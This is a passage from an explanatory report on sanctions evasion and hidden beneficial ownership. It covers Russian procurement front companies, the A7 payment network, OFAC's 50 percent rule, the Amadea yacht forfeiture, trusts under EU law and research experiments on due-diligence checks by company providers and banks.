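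Other records connect the emails to the goods. The New Hampshire house was Strandway's address of record and the delivery address for controlled equipment. Bank records show money arriving from Europe shortly before payments to American suppliers. Shipping papers listed false values, including $2,482 for an oscilloscope that Livshits had bought for about $25,000. US law requires exporters to report controlled goods and anything worth more than $2,500, so the figure appears to have been chosen to fall just below that threshold.

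The Insider, working mainly from Russian company registers, customs data and government contracts, found that Serniya's foreign and Russian companies shared directors, founders, addresses and telephone numbers. It also found that about 20 people had been associated with the foreign companies at various times. Those companies supplied Russia with goods worth $89.1 million. A shared telephone number is weaker evidence than an email ordering a purchase, because the number could belong to an accountant who serves unrelated clients. The customs data provide further evidence of a link, since they show that the companies also traded with each other.

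### Shorter chains

Iranian buyers used a much simpler arrangement to buy some American sonar parts. Reza Dindar, an Iranian citizen, managed New Port Sourcing Solutions in Xi'an, China. In 2011 and 2012, he and others bought parts for three military sonar systems from a supplier in Washington state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian national pleads guilty in scheme to smuggle military related technology* (2026), they claimed a company in China would use the parts but planned to send them to Iran. The Associated Press's *Iranian extradited to US to face 2014 smuggling indictment* (2026) gives the price as $97,600.

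New Port both bought the goods and acted as the intermediary. Dindar managed it himself, and prosecutors did not accuse him of using a hired director. He needed to hide where the goods were going, and a Chinese company with a false story was enough to do that.

A grand jury indicted Dindar in 2014, but he had been living in China and Iran, which have no extradition treaties with the United States. Police in Panama arrested him in July 2025. JNS's *Iranian national sentenced to 18 months for smuggling U.S. military sonar parts* (2026) reports that the judge noted the age of the offence and the time he had already spent in a Panamanian prison.

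Front companies can also hide a seller. The Estonian company Keystone Shipping imported Russian bitumen in breach of European Union sanctions. According to Mondaq's summary of a January 2026 judgment, the company and its sole director, Andrey Kolesnikov, admitted creating false sales involving front companies in places such as Kazakhstan and Hong Kong. One employee's job was to track changes in the sanctions so that Keystone could adjust its methods. The court fined the company €250,000 and Kolesnikov €32,110, and confiscated bitumen worth €179,200.

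Victor Labin, Ruslan Labin and a third defendant, all convicted in Belgium, also sent goods through Kazakhstan and Hong Kong, but in the opposite direction. According to Mondaq, their shipments for Russia's defence sector included rare earths and an explosives detector. Victor Labin was sentenced to five years in prison, with one suspended, and Ruslan Labin to six years in his absence. They probably used the same route as Keystone because companies in those places can still trade with both Russia and the West, and the overlap isn't evidence of a link between the two cases.

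### Paying without a sanctioned name

Sometimes the owner's name is public, and investigators are trying to find out whose money the company is using. Nadir Valiyev, an Azerbaijani, owned ENEX Premium Trading, a grain trading company registered in St Kitts and Nevis. When he opened British accounts for it, he said the money came from his personal wealth and earlier businesses.

Britain's National Crime Agency traced the funds to ENEX's accounts in China, which had received tens of millions of pounds from suspected front companies between July and September 2024. The United States has since sanctioned the companies that paid ENEX for helping to sell Iranian oil and sending money to the Qods Force, Iran's military unit for foreign operations. ENEX agreed to forfeit more than $5.2 million, according to the agency's *Millions forfeited by company linked to suspected money laundering and sanctions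 evasion* (2026). Valiyev denied any crime, and the settlement is not an admission or evidence of one.

A bank that checked the payers against the American sanctions list when the money arrived would not have found them, because the United States had not yet added them.

A7, a Russian payment network created in 2024, offers to keep its customers' names out of payments on a far larger scale. Kyiv Independent's *UK targets crypto networks and shell companies helping Russia dodge sanctions* (2026) reports that Ilan Shor, an Israeli-Moldovan businessman, leads the network and owns most of it. The Russian state bank Promsvyazbank owns a minority share. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that, according to the US Treasury, A7 uses hundreds of "sub-agents" so that no Russian or sanctioned customer appears in the payment chain.

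Suppose a Russian factory owes a foreign supplier a million dollars. In a simple scheme, the factory pays a payment network in roubles, and a trading company in a third country pays the supplier in dollars. The supplier's bank sees only the trading company and an invoice with an innocent reason for the payment. Biometric Update's *Business identity checks face limits* lists shell companies and false invoices among the methods that authorities attribute to A7.

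HM Treasury's *UK leads way in disrupting shadowy Russian sanctions evasion network* repeats A7's claim that it settled more than $86 billion of transactions in its first year. A7 has a reason to exaggerate, since the figure advertises its services to companies that banks have turned away.

### Do designations stop a network?

A designation adds a person or company to a sanctions list and usually freezes their assets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* announced designations of Serniya, Sertal and several of their foreign fronts on 31 March 2022. The designations covered the three European companies that had sent money to Strandway, but not Strandway itself.

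The part of the network in the United States kept working. On 26 April, less than four weeks later, Yermolenko opened an account for a new company, JJ Networks. The next day he deposited a cheque for about $44,400 and moved almost all of the money to Strandway and another of Livshits's companies. Brayman sent at least four more shipments to Hamburg by 10 May. According to The Insider, Bogonikolos placed another order in August.

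Livshits ran into difficulties that spring, when a Hong Kong freight company refused to send the spectrum analyser to Russia and the Florida supplier cut off contact. But both were reacting to the wider sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and the freight company refused before the Treasury had designated anyone at Serniya. A designation helps a supplier only if the order includes the designated name or the supplier investigates further.

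Arrests probably did more damage, because they removed the people who could open accounts and receive parcels. But the network kept trying after Estonian officers stopped Vadim Konoshchenok at the Russian border in October 2022 with semiconductors and thousands of rifle bullets in his car. Four weeks later they stopped him there again, with about 20 cases of bullets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian Nationals, Including Suspected FSB Officer, and Two U.S. Nationals Charged* describes him as a self-identified colonel in the FSB, Russia's main security service. Estonia arrested him that December and later extradited him to the United States, but prosecutors dropped the case when he returned to Russia in the 2024 prisoner exchange.

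The Treasury's account contains a clearer example of a replacement company. In 2018 it designated Divetechnoservices, which had supplied diving equipment to the FSB. Optima, a Finnish freight company, evaded the sanctions by buying equipment for Divetechnoservices, and in September 2020 the Treasury designated Nikita Kovalevskij for acting for Optima. Kovalevskij registered a new Finnish front, Quantlog, also in 2020. If he did so after his designation, as the Treasury's wording suggests, he took at most 99 days. The Treasury designated Quantlog in March 2022, at least 15 months after he registered it.

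These cases make networks look more resilient than they may be on average. If a network gives up after a designation, it makes no further shipments for prosecutors to describe. The cases also can't show how much less Russia or Iran managed to buy, or how much more they paid, which would take trade and price data.

The British government doesn't seem to expect designations alone to be enough against A7. It made the network a main target of new sanctions in May 2026, and three months later it issued a nationwide alert to help businesses recognise A7's methods. It also plans to raise the maximum fine for a sanctions breach from 50 to 100 per cent of the breach's value. Michael O'Kane, a sanctions lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *UK leads way in disrupting sanctions evasion network* (2026), points out that most British penalties so far have involved negligence or failures of internal controls.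 Higher fines may make careless firms more careful, but they are less likely to deter someone who already plans to deceive a bank.

The United States also blocks any company in which designated people together own at least 50 per cent, even if the Treasury has never named it. A designated person therefore can't avoid sanctions by forming a new company and holding the shares himself. If he puts the shares in the name of someone who isn't on the list, the authorities may have to prove that he still owns them.

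## When does a relative, associate or trustee hold assets for a sanctioned oligarch?

A sanctioned owner who puts assets in someone else's name often chooses a daughter, a nephew or an old business friend. A father is unlikely to ask his daughter for an undated resignation letter, because he expects her to do as he asks and she may expect to inherit the assets.

A relative's ownership is also easier to explain. If Karel, the driver who posed as the owner of Larch Freight's yard, owned a villa on the Riviera, any bank would ask where he got the money. A billionaire's daughter can truthfully say that it came from her father. Rich people do give or leave houses, companies and money to their children. A genuine gift and a sham can begin with the same signed transfer form, and the father may spend every August in the villa either way. The difference is whether he can still decide what happens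 to the villa, or would get the money if his daughter sold it.

If a sanctioned oligarch's daughter owns a villa, a government can put her on the sanctions list too, which freezes everything she owns. It can instead leave her off the list and freeze only the villa, on the ground that it is really her father's. This second option requires a legal test for deciding whose villa it is.

### The American, British and European tests

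The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, calls frozen property "blocked". Under its 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if listed people together own half or more of it. The rule is based on ownership, not influence. *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the rule as a bright line for companies in which a listed person had only a minority stake.

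OFAC's 50% rule became less clear-cut on 31 March 2026, when OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions. The agency reported "numerous instances" of sanctioned people using trusts, proxies and straw owners. It defines a sham as an arrangement that hides a "continuing interest in property" instead of ending it, and it will disregard the paperwork if the economic reality is different. Mondaq's *The 50% Rule Is Dead, Long Live the 50% Rule* concludes that applying the rule is now only the minimum check a business must make.

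Under Britain's Russia sanctions regulations, a listed person owns or controls a company if he has more than half of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of the board. He also controls it if it is reasonable to expect that he could, by whatever means, get the company to do what he wants if he chose to.

The European Union freezes assets "belonging to, owned, held or controlled by" a person on its sanctions list. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EM System* on 12 March 2026 that these can include the funds of a company that is not itself on the list, according to Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2026* (2026).

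### A gift that takes a holding from 60 to 40 per cent

Suppose Viktor, a mining magnate, owns 60 per cent of a copper company and an unrelated investor owns the other 40. A week before the United States, Britain and the EU sanction him, Viktor gives a third of his shares to his daughter Anna, who is not under sanctions herself. He now owns 40 per cent of the company and she owns 20.

| | If the gift is genuine | If Viktor still directs Anna's shares and takes the profit |
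|---|---|---|
| United States | His 40 per cent is blocked, but the company is not | Her 20 per cent counts as his, so he has 60 and the company is blocked |
| Britain | He no longer owns a majority, but may still control the company in some other way | He controls the company, because 60 per cent of the votes follow his wishes |
| European Union | His own shares are frozen, but not the company's funds unless he controls them in some other way | Authorities can freeze Anna's shares and the company's funds |

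The American result would change if OFAC listed Anna too. Their holdings would add up to 60 per cent, so it would no longer matter whether the gift was real. The British test is hardest to apply when the gift is genuine but Anna usually takes her father's advice. A bank then has to guess whether she would obey an order from Viktor, even though he may never have given her one.

Viktor's gift already shows several of OFAC's red flags. He received nothing for the shares, and Mondaq quotes OFAC's warning that a transfer to a relative "can be evidence of a sham transaction". Akin's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Advisory on Sham Transactions, Identifies Red Flags* also lists transfers made just before or after a designation. But lack of payment is much more suspicious in a sale than in a gift from parent to child, which is normally free. OFAC accepts that no factor is decisive, alone or in combination.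 Anna's later conduct is better evidence. If she votes against her father or sells to somebody he dislikes, the shares are probably hers.

Davis Polk, a law firm, objects that OFAC has not explained what would keep the sham exception from overriding the 50 percent rule. Previously, a bank that found that Viktor owned 40 per cent of a company could stop checking. According to Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, recent penalties had already made lawyers unsure how OFAC interprets the rule. The objection is stronger for businesses that have only the share register to go on than for those that know Viktor still gives the orders.

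### The yacht with two owners

The US government seized the *Amadea*, a 348-foot superyacht, in Fiji in April 2022. It said the real owner was Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman whom it had sanctioned in 2018. Another Russian businessman, Eduard Khudainatov, said the yacht was his. His British Virgin Islands company, Millemarin, held the legal title, which the government didn't dispute.

In *United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea*, Judge Ho found that a September 2021 agreement was decisive. Under it, Millemarin would sell the yacht for €225 million to Errigal, a Cayman Islands company formed six days earlier. After the first payment, Errigal could use the yacht and start work on it, and had to pay for its upkeep. On paper, Errigal belonged to Evgeniy Kochman, chairman of the company that managed the *Amadea*. But all €225 million came from accounts in the name of Alisa Gadzhieva,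 Kerimov's niece, and went straight to Millemarin's parent company.

The parties never signed the closing papers, so Millemarin remained the registered owner. In November 2021 an employee of the management company wrote that Evgeniy, apparently Kochman, had met "the Principal", whom she did not name. She said Millemarin would stay on the register until May, but in practice they aimed to change the registration earlier, "when the yacht will be a long way from Europe". Millemarin's director was worried because the buyer had paid in full and she was obliged to hand over the title. Errigal then signed an addendum promising to cover every cost and any loss of the yacht, an arrangement much like the indemnities nominee directors get.

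Kerimov's family were the only people who used the *Amadea* after the sale. They took three trips, ending with a Caribbean cruise in early 2022. An interior designer charged €1 million to plan a seven-month refit that would remove the jacuzzi and turn a dining room into a gym. All the evidence indicated that he was following the Kerimovs' wishes.

### Khudainatov's reply

Khudainatov maintained that he had commissioned the yacht, and that he and his family had used it before September 2021. He said the agreement with Errigal let Kochman use the yacht temporarily while looking for charter guests and a buyer, that it was not a sale, and that the parties later cancelled it. He also said that the Kerimovs were charter guests, and that Gadzhieva had enough money of her own to lend Errigal the €225 million.

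Ho accepted almost none of this. The agreement was worded as a sale throughout, and nobody had returned the money. There was a contract for a €5 million charter, but the captain had never heard of one, and Khudainatov's lawyers conceded that a bank had refused to process the payment. Their own yachting expert admitted that he had never seen a charter guest order a seven-month refit.

The loan looked even more suspicious. Gadzhieva had supposedly lent the money for ten years at 3.5 per cent, without security, to a company with no assets. Khudainatov's economist agreed that this seemed irrational. He suggested that rich Russians often do each other favours, but couldn't say what this favour was. The loan agreement carried the signature of Damian Magee, one of two lawyers from a corporate services firm who served as Errigal's directors. Magee did not remember signing it, and a search of the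 firm's computers found no trace of it. Ho concluded that somebody had probably forged the signature.

Khudainatov also damaged his own case by missing all three sessions the government scheduled to question him under oath. Ho therefore refused to consider his written statement, which left very little first-hand evidence for his version of events.

### What the courts decided about the *Amadea*

In an American civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself, and anyone who wants to keep it must first show a stake in it. A straw owner can't do this because, as the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. The M/Y Amadea* (2026), a person who holds title for somebody else suffers no injury when the government takes the property.

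The government has to produce initial evidence that the claimant is a straw owner. The claimant must then prove that he probably had more than title, such as possession, control or a financial stake. Ho ruled on 10 March 2025 that Khudainatov had not proved this. Nobody else had filed a claim, so Ho ordered the forfeiture eight days later. The appeal court upheld his decision on 1 June 2026.

Neither court decided that Kerimov owned the *Amadea*. Ho had "grave doubts" that Gadzhieva could have paid without her uncle's help, but he did not need to settle the question. He thought members of the Kerimov family had enjoyed the benefits of ownership after the sale, which is not a finding that Kerimov himself did. Khudainatov may have been the true owner until September 2021, although Ho doubted it. If so, Khudainatov became a straw owner by selling the yacht and leaving his company's name on the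 register.

SuperyachtNews' *What's next for Amadea?* quotes a complaint from Khudainatov's side that the ruling sets a "dangerous precedent" by denying the rightful owner a hearing. The complaint has some merit, because the registered owner lost a yacht without the government having to prove at trial whose it was. But Khudainatov had a four-day hearing on whether he had a stake, where his lawyers conceded that he had not been aboard the yacht or paid any of its costs since the sale. Errigal had agreed to buy the *Amadea*, and the full price had been paid, but it did not come forward with a claim. Anyone claiming the yacht on Errigal's behalf would have had to explain where the money came from.

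### Kerimov's trust and the firm that knew him

Several more layers separated Kerimov's name from his American investments. According to OFAC (2025), managers of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, visited his estate in France twice in 2016, flying at least once on his private aircraft. He agreed to invest in a US company, and the managers then settled the details with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor". A Guernsey partnership called Prosperity sent the $20 million.

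In July 2017, nine months before the United States sanctioned Kerimov, the Heritage Trust was formed in Delaware to hold his American assets. The trust owned a British Virgin Islands company, which owned Prosperity. A banker who worked for the family testified in the *Amadea* case that only Kerimov had put money into the trust.

After the designation, GVA sought legal advice and was told that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. OFAC says this advice was wrong, since Kerimov still had an interest in Prosperity through the trust. Comsure, a consultancy, explains in *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* that the 50 percent rule applies to companies, whereas a listed person's interest in a trust, however small, blocks the whole asset. On that reading, a listed person's 10 percent interest would freeze everything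 in a trust but would leave a company free to trade.

The lawyers warned GVA that Kerimov must not be involved in any sale, even indirectly. GVA nevertheless tried to sell the investment in 2019 and 2020, and consulted Gadzhiev both times. In 2019 it showed him the terms before formally proposing the sale to the American fiduciary who had to approve any sale for the trust. The fiduciary rejected the proposal. The refusal suggests that the trust's American representatives could block a sale, but it didn't help GVA, because OFAC's case depended on Kerimov's interest in the money and on what the managers knew.

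OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, $215,988,868. Just under $2 million of this was for withholding documents. GVA had handed over about 173 documents and certified that there were no more, then found roughly 1,300 others two years later. OFAC had blocked the trust in June 2022, when it held about $1.3 billion and, according to OFAC, was about to move all of it out of the country.

This is the regulator's account, but GVA helped to prove it by saying in a 2023 court filing that Kerimov had "installed" Gadzhiev to manage the investment. A fund whose managers had never been to France would have seen only a Guernsey partnership and a nephew whom OFAC did not list until November 2022. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm without inside knowledge must find out.

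### Trusts under EU law

On 21 May 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on three cases about trusts. The first concerned companies that a trust with a Swiss trustee owned through a Bermuda company. According to the court's press release, *Restrictive measures* (2026), the settlor had ceased to be a beneficiary before the EU imposed sanctions in 2022. The Italian authorities froze the assets anyway, and the court held that EU law allows this.

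The law firm Squire Patton Boggs draws one test from the three judgments. A freeze covers assets in a trust if the listed person still has the power, in law or only in fact, to use them, benefit from them, dispose of them or influence how the trustee handles them. Mondaq's *Application of EU Sanctions Law to Trust Structures* lists signs of this power, including informal influence, a right to replace the people who run the trust and a way to take the assets back.

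The other two cases concerned listed beneficiaries. Some trust deeds contain a clause that bars a beneficiary from receiving anything while he is under sanctions. Morgan Lewis' *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Ownership and Control Criteria* (2026) explains that the court decided neither such a clause nor the law under which the trust was formed settles whether the trust holds assets for him. Otherwise a lawyer could protect a sanctioned person's assets just by adding the clause to the deed.

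The EU test is wider than the one in Jersey's *Esteem* case, where the court found that a settlor did not control a trust even though the trustees had granted every known request. A national authority applying the EU test would at least have to ask why the trustees had always agreed.

*Europe's trusts at risk*, in the Brussels Times, set out the main objection before the court ruled. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides who gets what, so a beneficiary has no legal claim to anything until the trustee pays it out. Suppose Viktor's late mother left money in such a trust for him and her eleven grandchildren. If he has never received a cent and the trustee ignores his calls, it is hard to see why the money should count as his, and a freeze would hurt the grandchildren. The rulings leave room for that argument because they depend on what the listed person can actually do, though the family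 might wait a long time for a court to hear it.

### Associates of someone who owns nothing

Control tests can also apply to people whose power comes from a job. Dmitry Kiselyov, who is under EU sanctions, runs Rossiya Segodnya, the Russian state media company that operated in Estonia as Sputnik. *Estonia*, a blog post by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that Estonian prosecutors charged Mati-Dmitri Terestal and Elena Cherysheva with receiving €500,000 from a sanctioned person and working for Kiselyov's benefit.

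After the outlet closed, Terestal allegedly kept it going through a front entity. According to Mondaq, a court convicted him in January 2025 and gave him a suspended sentence of two years and four months. In October 2025, an appeal court discussed what counts as control and upheld the conviction. It disagreed with the lower court on several points, including whether merely hiring staff gives a sanctioned person an "economic resource". The case also involved equipment and other assets.

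Another Estonian court also read the same phrase broadly. Duane Morris' *Estonia* (2026) reports that the court convicted Aleksei Toom for writing more than 100 articles for Baltnews, a portal that it found Kiselyov controlled. Toom's job ended in 2020, but he kept writing under a pen name until December 2023. He received a nine-month suspended sentence. Neither man was managing a fortune, and the courts did not need to find that Kiselyov owned any shares. The front entity and the pen name hid who was doing the work.

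### What protects an honest relative?

Courts sometimes find that an accused straw owner is the real owner. Ho cites an American forfeiture case about a red Hummer in which the court accepted the registered owner's claim because he had bought, insured and maintained the car, kept the keys and done 75 per cent of the driving. In another case, about a building in Tonawanda, New York, the court treated a father as a straw owner because he held the title but someone else collected the rent, paid the mortgage and arranged the repairs. Neither case involved sanctions, but both depended on the kind of evidence that would help or hurt Anna.

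A family tie is weak evidence that someone holds assets for a sanctioned relative. Relatives trust each other, which makes a sham transfer more likely, but they are also more likely to give each other real gifts. Officials who inferred concealment from the tie alone would punish people for who their relatives are. OFAC avoided this problem in its stated ground for listing Gadzhiev, which was that he had acted, or claimed to act, for his uncle. But if officials ignored family ties altogether, anyone who expected sanctions could quickly shield his property by transferring it to his children.

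The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Khudainatov had to prove his stake, but Ho thought he would have lost under any standard because so many facts were undisputed. The burden could matter more for Anna. If her father gave her the shares only a month ago, she has no record of votes or dividends to show a judge. A bank can turn her away without a judge's permission, and it may do so before she has ever voted, for fear of a penalty as large as GVA's.

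## Where must the hidden owner be named, and how well does that check work?

A bank that turns Anna away has at least asked who really owns the shares. Anyone who wants to use a company in secret is normally asked this twice, by the corporate service provider that forms the company and by the bank that opens its account. Both are supposed to carry out customer due diligence.

### What providers and banks ask for

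In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report inventing 21 consultants to find out whether providers ask for proof of identity. When one of these consultants emailed a provider in St Kitts about forming a company, the provider sent a typical list of requirements. He would need certified copies of his passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus reference letters from a bank and a business contact. The letter writers had to send these directly to the provider, presumably so that he couldn't write them himself.

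Under FATF's rules, a bank also needs proof that the company exists, its by-laws, its registered address and, above all, proof of the beneficial owner's identity, according to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). The bank can check a verified copy of the owner's passport or meet the owner in person.

| Question about Larch Freight | Usual evidence | What the bank may still have to take on trust |
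|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | Certificate of incorporation, by-laws, registered address | That it carries freight |
| Who is Ines? | Certified passport copy, or a visit to the branch | That she isn't acting for someone else |
| Where does she live? | Utility bills | Very little |
| Who owns the company? | Share register and a signed declaration | That Ines isn't holding the shares for Marta |
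| Where does the money come from? | Contracts, accounts, tax returns | That the papers are genuine and the money is hers |

The bank can check Ines's identity against her government-issued passport, but to establish who owns the company, it relies much more on what she and Tomas declare. Findley and his co-authors therefore distinguish verifying who a person is from verifying that this person really is the owner, two tasks that banks tend to treat as one. A bank can verify Ines's identity correctly and still be wrong about whether she owns the company.

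### The three-step test

Knobel (2026), in *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information*, sets out the test that FATF expects banks to apply to a company:

1. Name anyone who holds a set share of the company, often 25 per cent.
2. If nobody does, or if there is doubt about the people who do, name anyone who controls the company by other means.
3. If that produces nobody, or doubt remains, name the senior manager.

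Trusts have no threshold. The bank should identify the settlor, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anybody else with effective control.

Suppose Marta splits the shares in Larch Freight among five nominees, Ines and four of her friends, with 20 per cent each. A careless bank clerk finds that nobody holds 25 per cent. He asks Tomas whether anyone else controls the company, accepts his "no", and enters Tomas as the beneficial owner because he is the manager. The form is now complete, but the entry is false because Tomas is only a nominee director.

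A careful clerk would spend longer on the second step and ask who lent the company 480,000 euros, who holds a power of attorney and who will use the online banking. If the answers lead to Marta, and the five friends admit that they hold their shares for her, her stake has been 5 × 20 = 100 per cent all along, which is over the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent wouldn't fix this by itself. The clerk would stop at the first step with five names, none of them the real owner's, though he could question all five people and one might lie unconvincingly. Marta could also manage with one nominee. If Ines held all the shares and claimed them as her own, the clerk would stop at Ines unless something made him doubt her. The advantage of splitting the shares is that no shareholder has to tell the bank that she is the beneficial owner.

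Entering the manager's name under the third step is correct if, for example, five unrelated partners really do own a firm equally and none of them controls it. But the entry looks the same when a hidden owner controls the firm, unless the clerk also records how he ruled out control by somebody else.

A wrong name can also mislead a tax office abroad. Many countries exchange bank account data automatically, and for companies that mostly hold investments the data include the beneficial owners. If the bank has recorded Tomas as the owner, the tax office in Marta's country is not told about her. Knobel cites 2021 figures that list 20 accounts under Antarctica and more than 2.4 million Australian dollars under Bouvet Island, which has no inhabitants. Somebody probably picked the wrong country from a list, but the mistakes suggest that nobody was reading the entries closely.

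### What happened when researchers asked for secret companies

The *Global Shell Games* team, which included the two researchers who formed companies for StAR, sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries around 2010 and 2011. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company to limit his liability and taxes and keep his business confidential. He asked about the price and which identity documents he would need.

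The researchers varied the customer and assigned the versions to providers at random, so any difference in the answers should come from the email. The low-risk consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or Australia. The corruption-risk consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Papua New Guinea and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In another version, the customer offered to "pay a premium" for confidentiality.

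Of the providers that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. Others asked for something weaker than a certified copy, so 48 per cent in total fell short of the international standard. One provider told a terrorism-risk customer that it could form his company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The results below are for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

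| Customer | No documents asked for | Some documents | Certified documents | Refused | No reply | Certified documents, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 37% |
| Offers a premium | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 28% |

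The corruption risk reduced the demand for certified documents from 18.9 to 15.2 per cent of emails, which Findley and colleagues find particularly worrying. The last column is less alarming, because although providers were less likely to answer the corruption-risk customer, those who did asked him for certified documents about as often as they asked the Norwegian. This comparison is rougher than the main experiment, since the emails may have changed which providers replied. Asking both customers about equally often is still a bad result, because under FATF's risk-based approach the corruption-risk customer should get more scrutiny.

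Most of the providers in the international sample that never replied probably weren't using silence to screen out suspicious customers. When the researchers sent them a follow-up asking only whether they were still in business, 91 per cent ignored that too.

The most surprising result was that anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. Customers would need to approach about 25 providers in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for documents, but only 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, 41.5 per cent of those that replied asked for no documents, and only ten firms asked for certified ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, which appears to use data from the same experiment, also found that firms in rich countries followed the rules less often. Licensing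 may explain part of the gap, since several countries that regulated providers had near-perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them at all.

To pass this test, a provider only had to ask for the customer's passport. If Marta had sent Ines to buy the company, Ines could have supplied a certified copy of her own, and the researchers would have coded the provider as fully compliant.

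### Ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails that brought an offer requiring no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. The share that brought a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, although refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The first-round figures combine the international and American samples.

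The researchers give little weight to the small decline because they had searched harder for providers the second time, and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed in between. The lack of any improvement is harder to dismiss after a decade in which governments had passed many new rules on beneficial ownership.

The same paper compares the first experiment with a dataset of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant providers, a relationship the paper calls "relatively strong", but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between jurisdictions. In 2019 FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said the measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

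### Do banks check more carefully?

For their study of banks, the researchers formed real companies and told no direct lies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists where the companies came from, including Australia and New Zealand to represent low risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to represent corruption risk, and Pakistan to represent terrorist financing risk. Assistants emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, asking to open an account. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was so important.

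Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails. Only the Pakistani entities and the demand for secrecy made much difference, and both led more banks to refuse or not reply. Banks seemed to vary whether they would accept a customer, but not how closely they would check one. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and most of the effects the scholars expected did not appear.

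Because the assistants represented the companies but didn't own them, this was a better test of whether a nominee could pass the banks' checks. A bank that asked for "your passport" would have checked the assistant rather than the owner. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not insist that they belong to the owner. A bank like that would open Larch Freight's account based on Tomas's passport.

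An email exchange is only the first step in opening an account, and a compliance officer might have noticed the mistake once the forms arrived. We can't tell from the published replies how often that happens. Other evidence suggests that later checks are weak too. The researchers cite a 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator, which found that more than half the banks had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and that some excused this by saying the customer was "very nice".

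### The cellist's accounts

In 2014 the Swiss arm of Gazprombank, a Russian bank, opened accounts for two companies based in Cyprus and Panama. The Insider's *Four bankers guilty of aiding “Putin’s purse” Roldugin convicted in Zurich* identifies them as Med Media Network and International Media Overseas. Swiss banks use a document called Form A to record a customer's beneficial owner. In this case, the form named Sergei Roldugin, a Russian cellist.

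By the three-step test, the bank had a natural person, Roldugin, who claimed to own the money, but it should have doubted him. The Swiss news agency report *Bundesgericht bestätigt Urteile gegen Ex-Mitarbeiter der Gazprombank Schweiz*, published by cash.ch, gives the judges' reasons. He was not yet an internationally known musician, but the bank expected about 10 million francs to pass through the accounts. The plan involved offshore companies and accounts that would only pass money on. Roldugin was also a close friend of Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, and reportedly godfather to Putin's daughter.

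The money came from dividends paid by a Russian media company. According to cash.ch's *Fall Sergej Roldugin*, which carries a Reuters report, a judge calculated from the dividends that Roldugin's stake must have been worth more than 100 million francs. If a banker had asked how Roldugin, a cellist, came to own a stake that large, the banker would at least have had to record the answer.

The bank reported the accounts to the Swiss money-laundering authorities in April 2016, after journalists had written about Roldugin in the Panama Papers, and ended the relationship that September. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking law, reports that prosecutors opened a case after a complaint from FINMA, the financial regulator. They charged the client adviser and three members of the committee that reviewed compliance risks. Swissinfo quotes the indictment's description of people like Roldugin as "strawmen".

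The Zurich District Court convicted all four in March 2023 of failing to exercise due diligence in financial transactions. The High Court upheld the convictions in June 2024 and found that the men had deliberately failed to check who owned the money. Bluewin's *Sentences against ex-employees of Gazprombank Switzerland confirmed* (2026) reports that the High Court gave each man a suspended fine of 110 daily rates. The chief executive's rate was 3,000 francs, for a total of 330,000 francs, and the others' rates were between 350 and 500 francs. The four denied the charges throughout. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected their final appeals on 13 April 2026.

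No court decided whose money it was. It may have belonged to Roldugin, and the Kremlin has dismissed suggestions that it was Putin's as "Putinophobia". According to Villard (2026), in *Lack of due diligence in financial transactions*, this uncertainty raised the question of whether prosecutors must prove that the bank named the wrong owner. The Supreme Court held that they need not. Bankers commit an offence if their poor checks leave the owner's identity unclear, but not if they have identified the right person.

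If prosecutors had to identify the real owner before bankers could be convicted, the law would give bankers the most protection when the owner was well hidden. In this case, prosecutors could not have named another owner even with the bank's files. Convicting the bankers may still seem harsh, because the form might have been true.

### Why do the checks fail?

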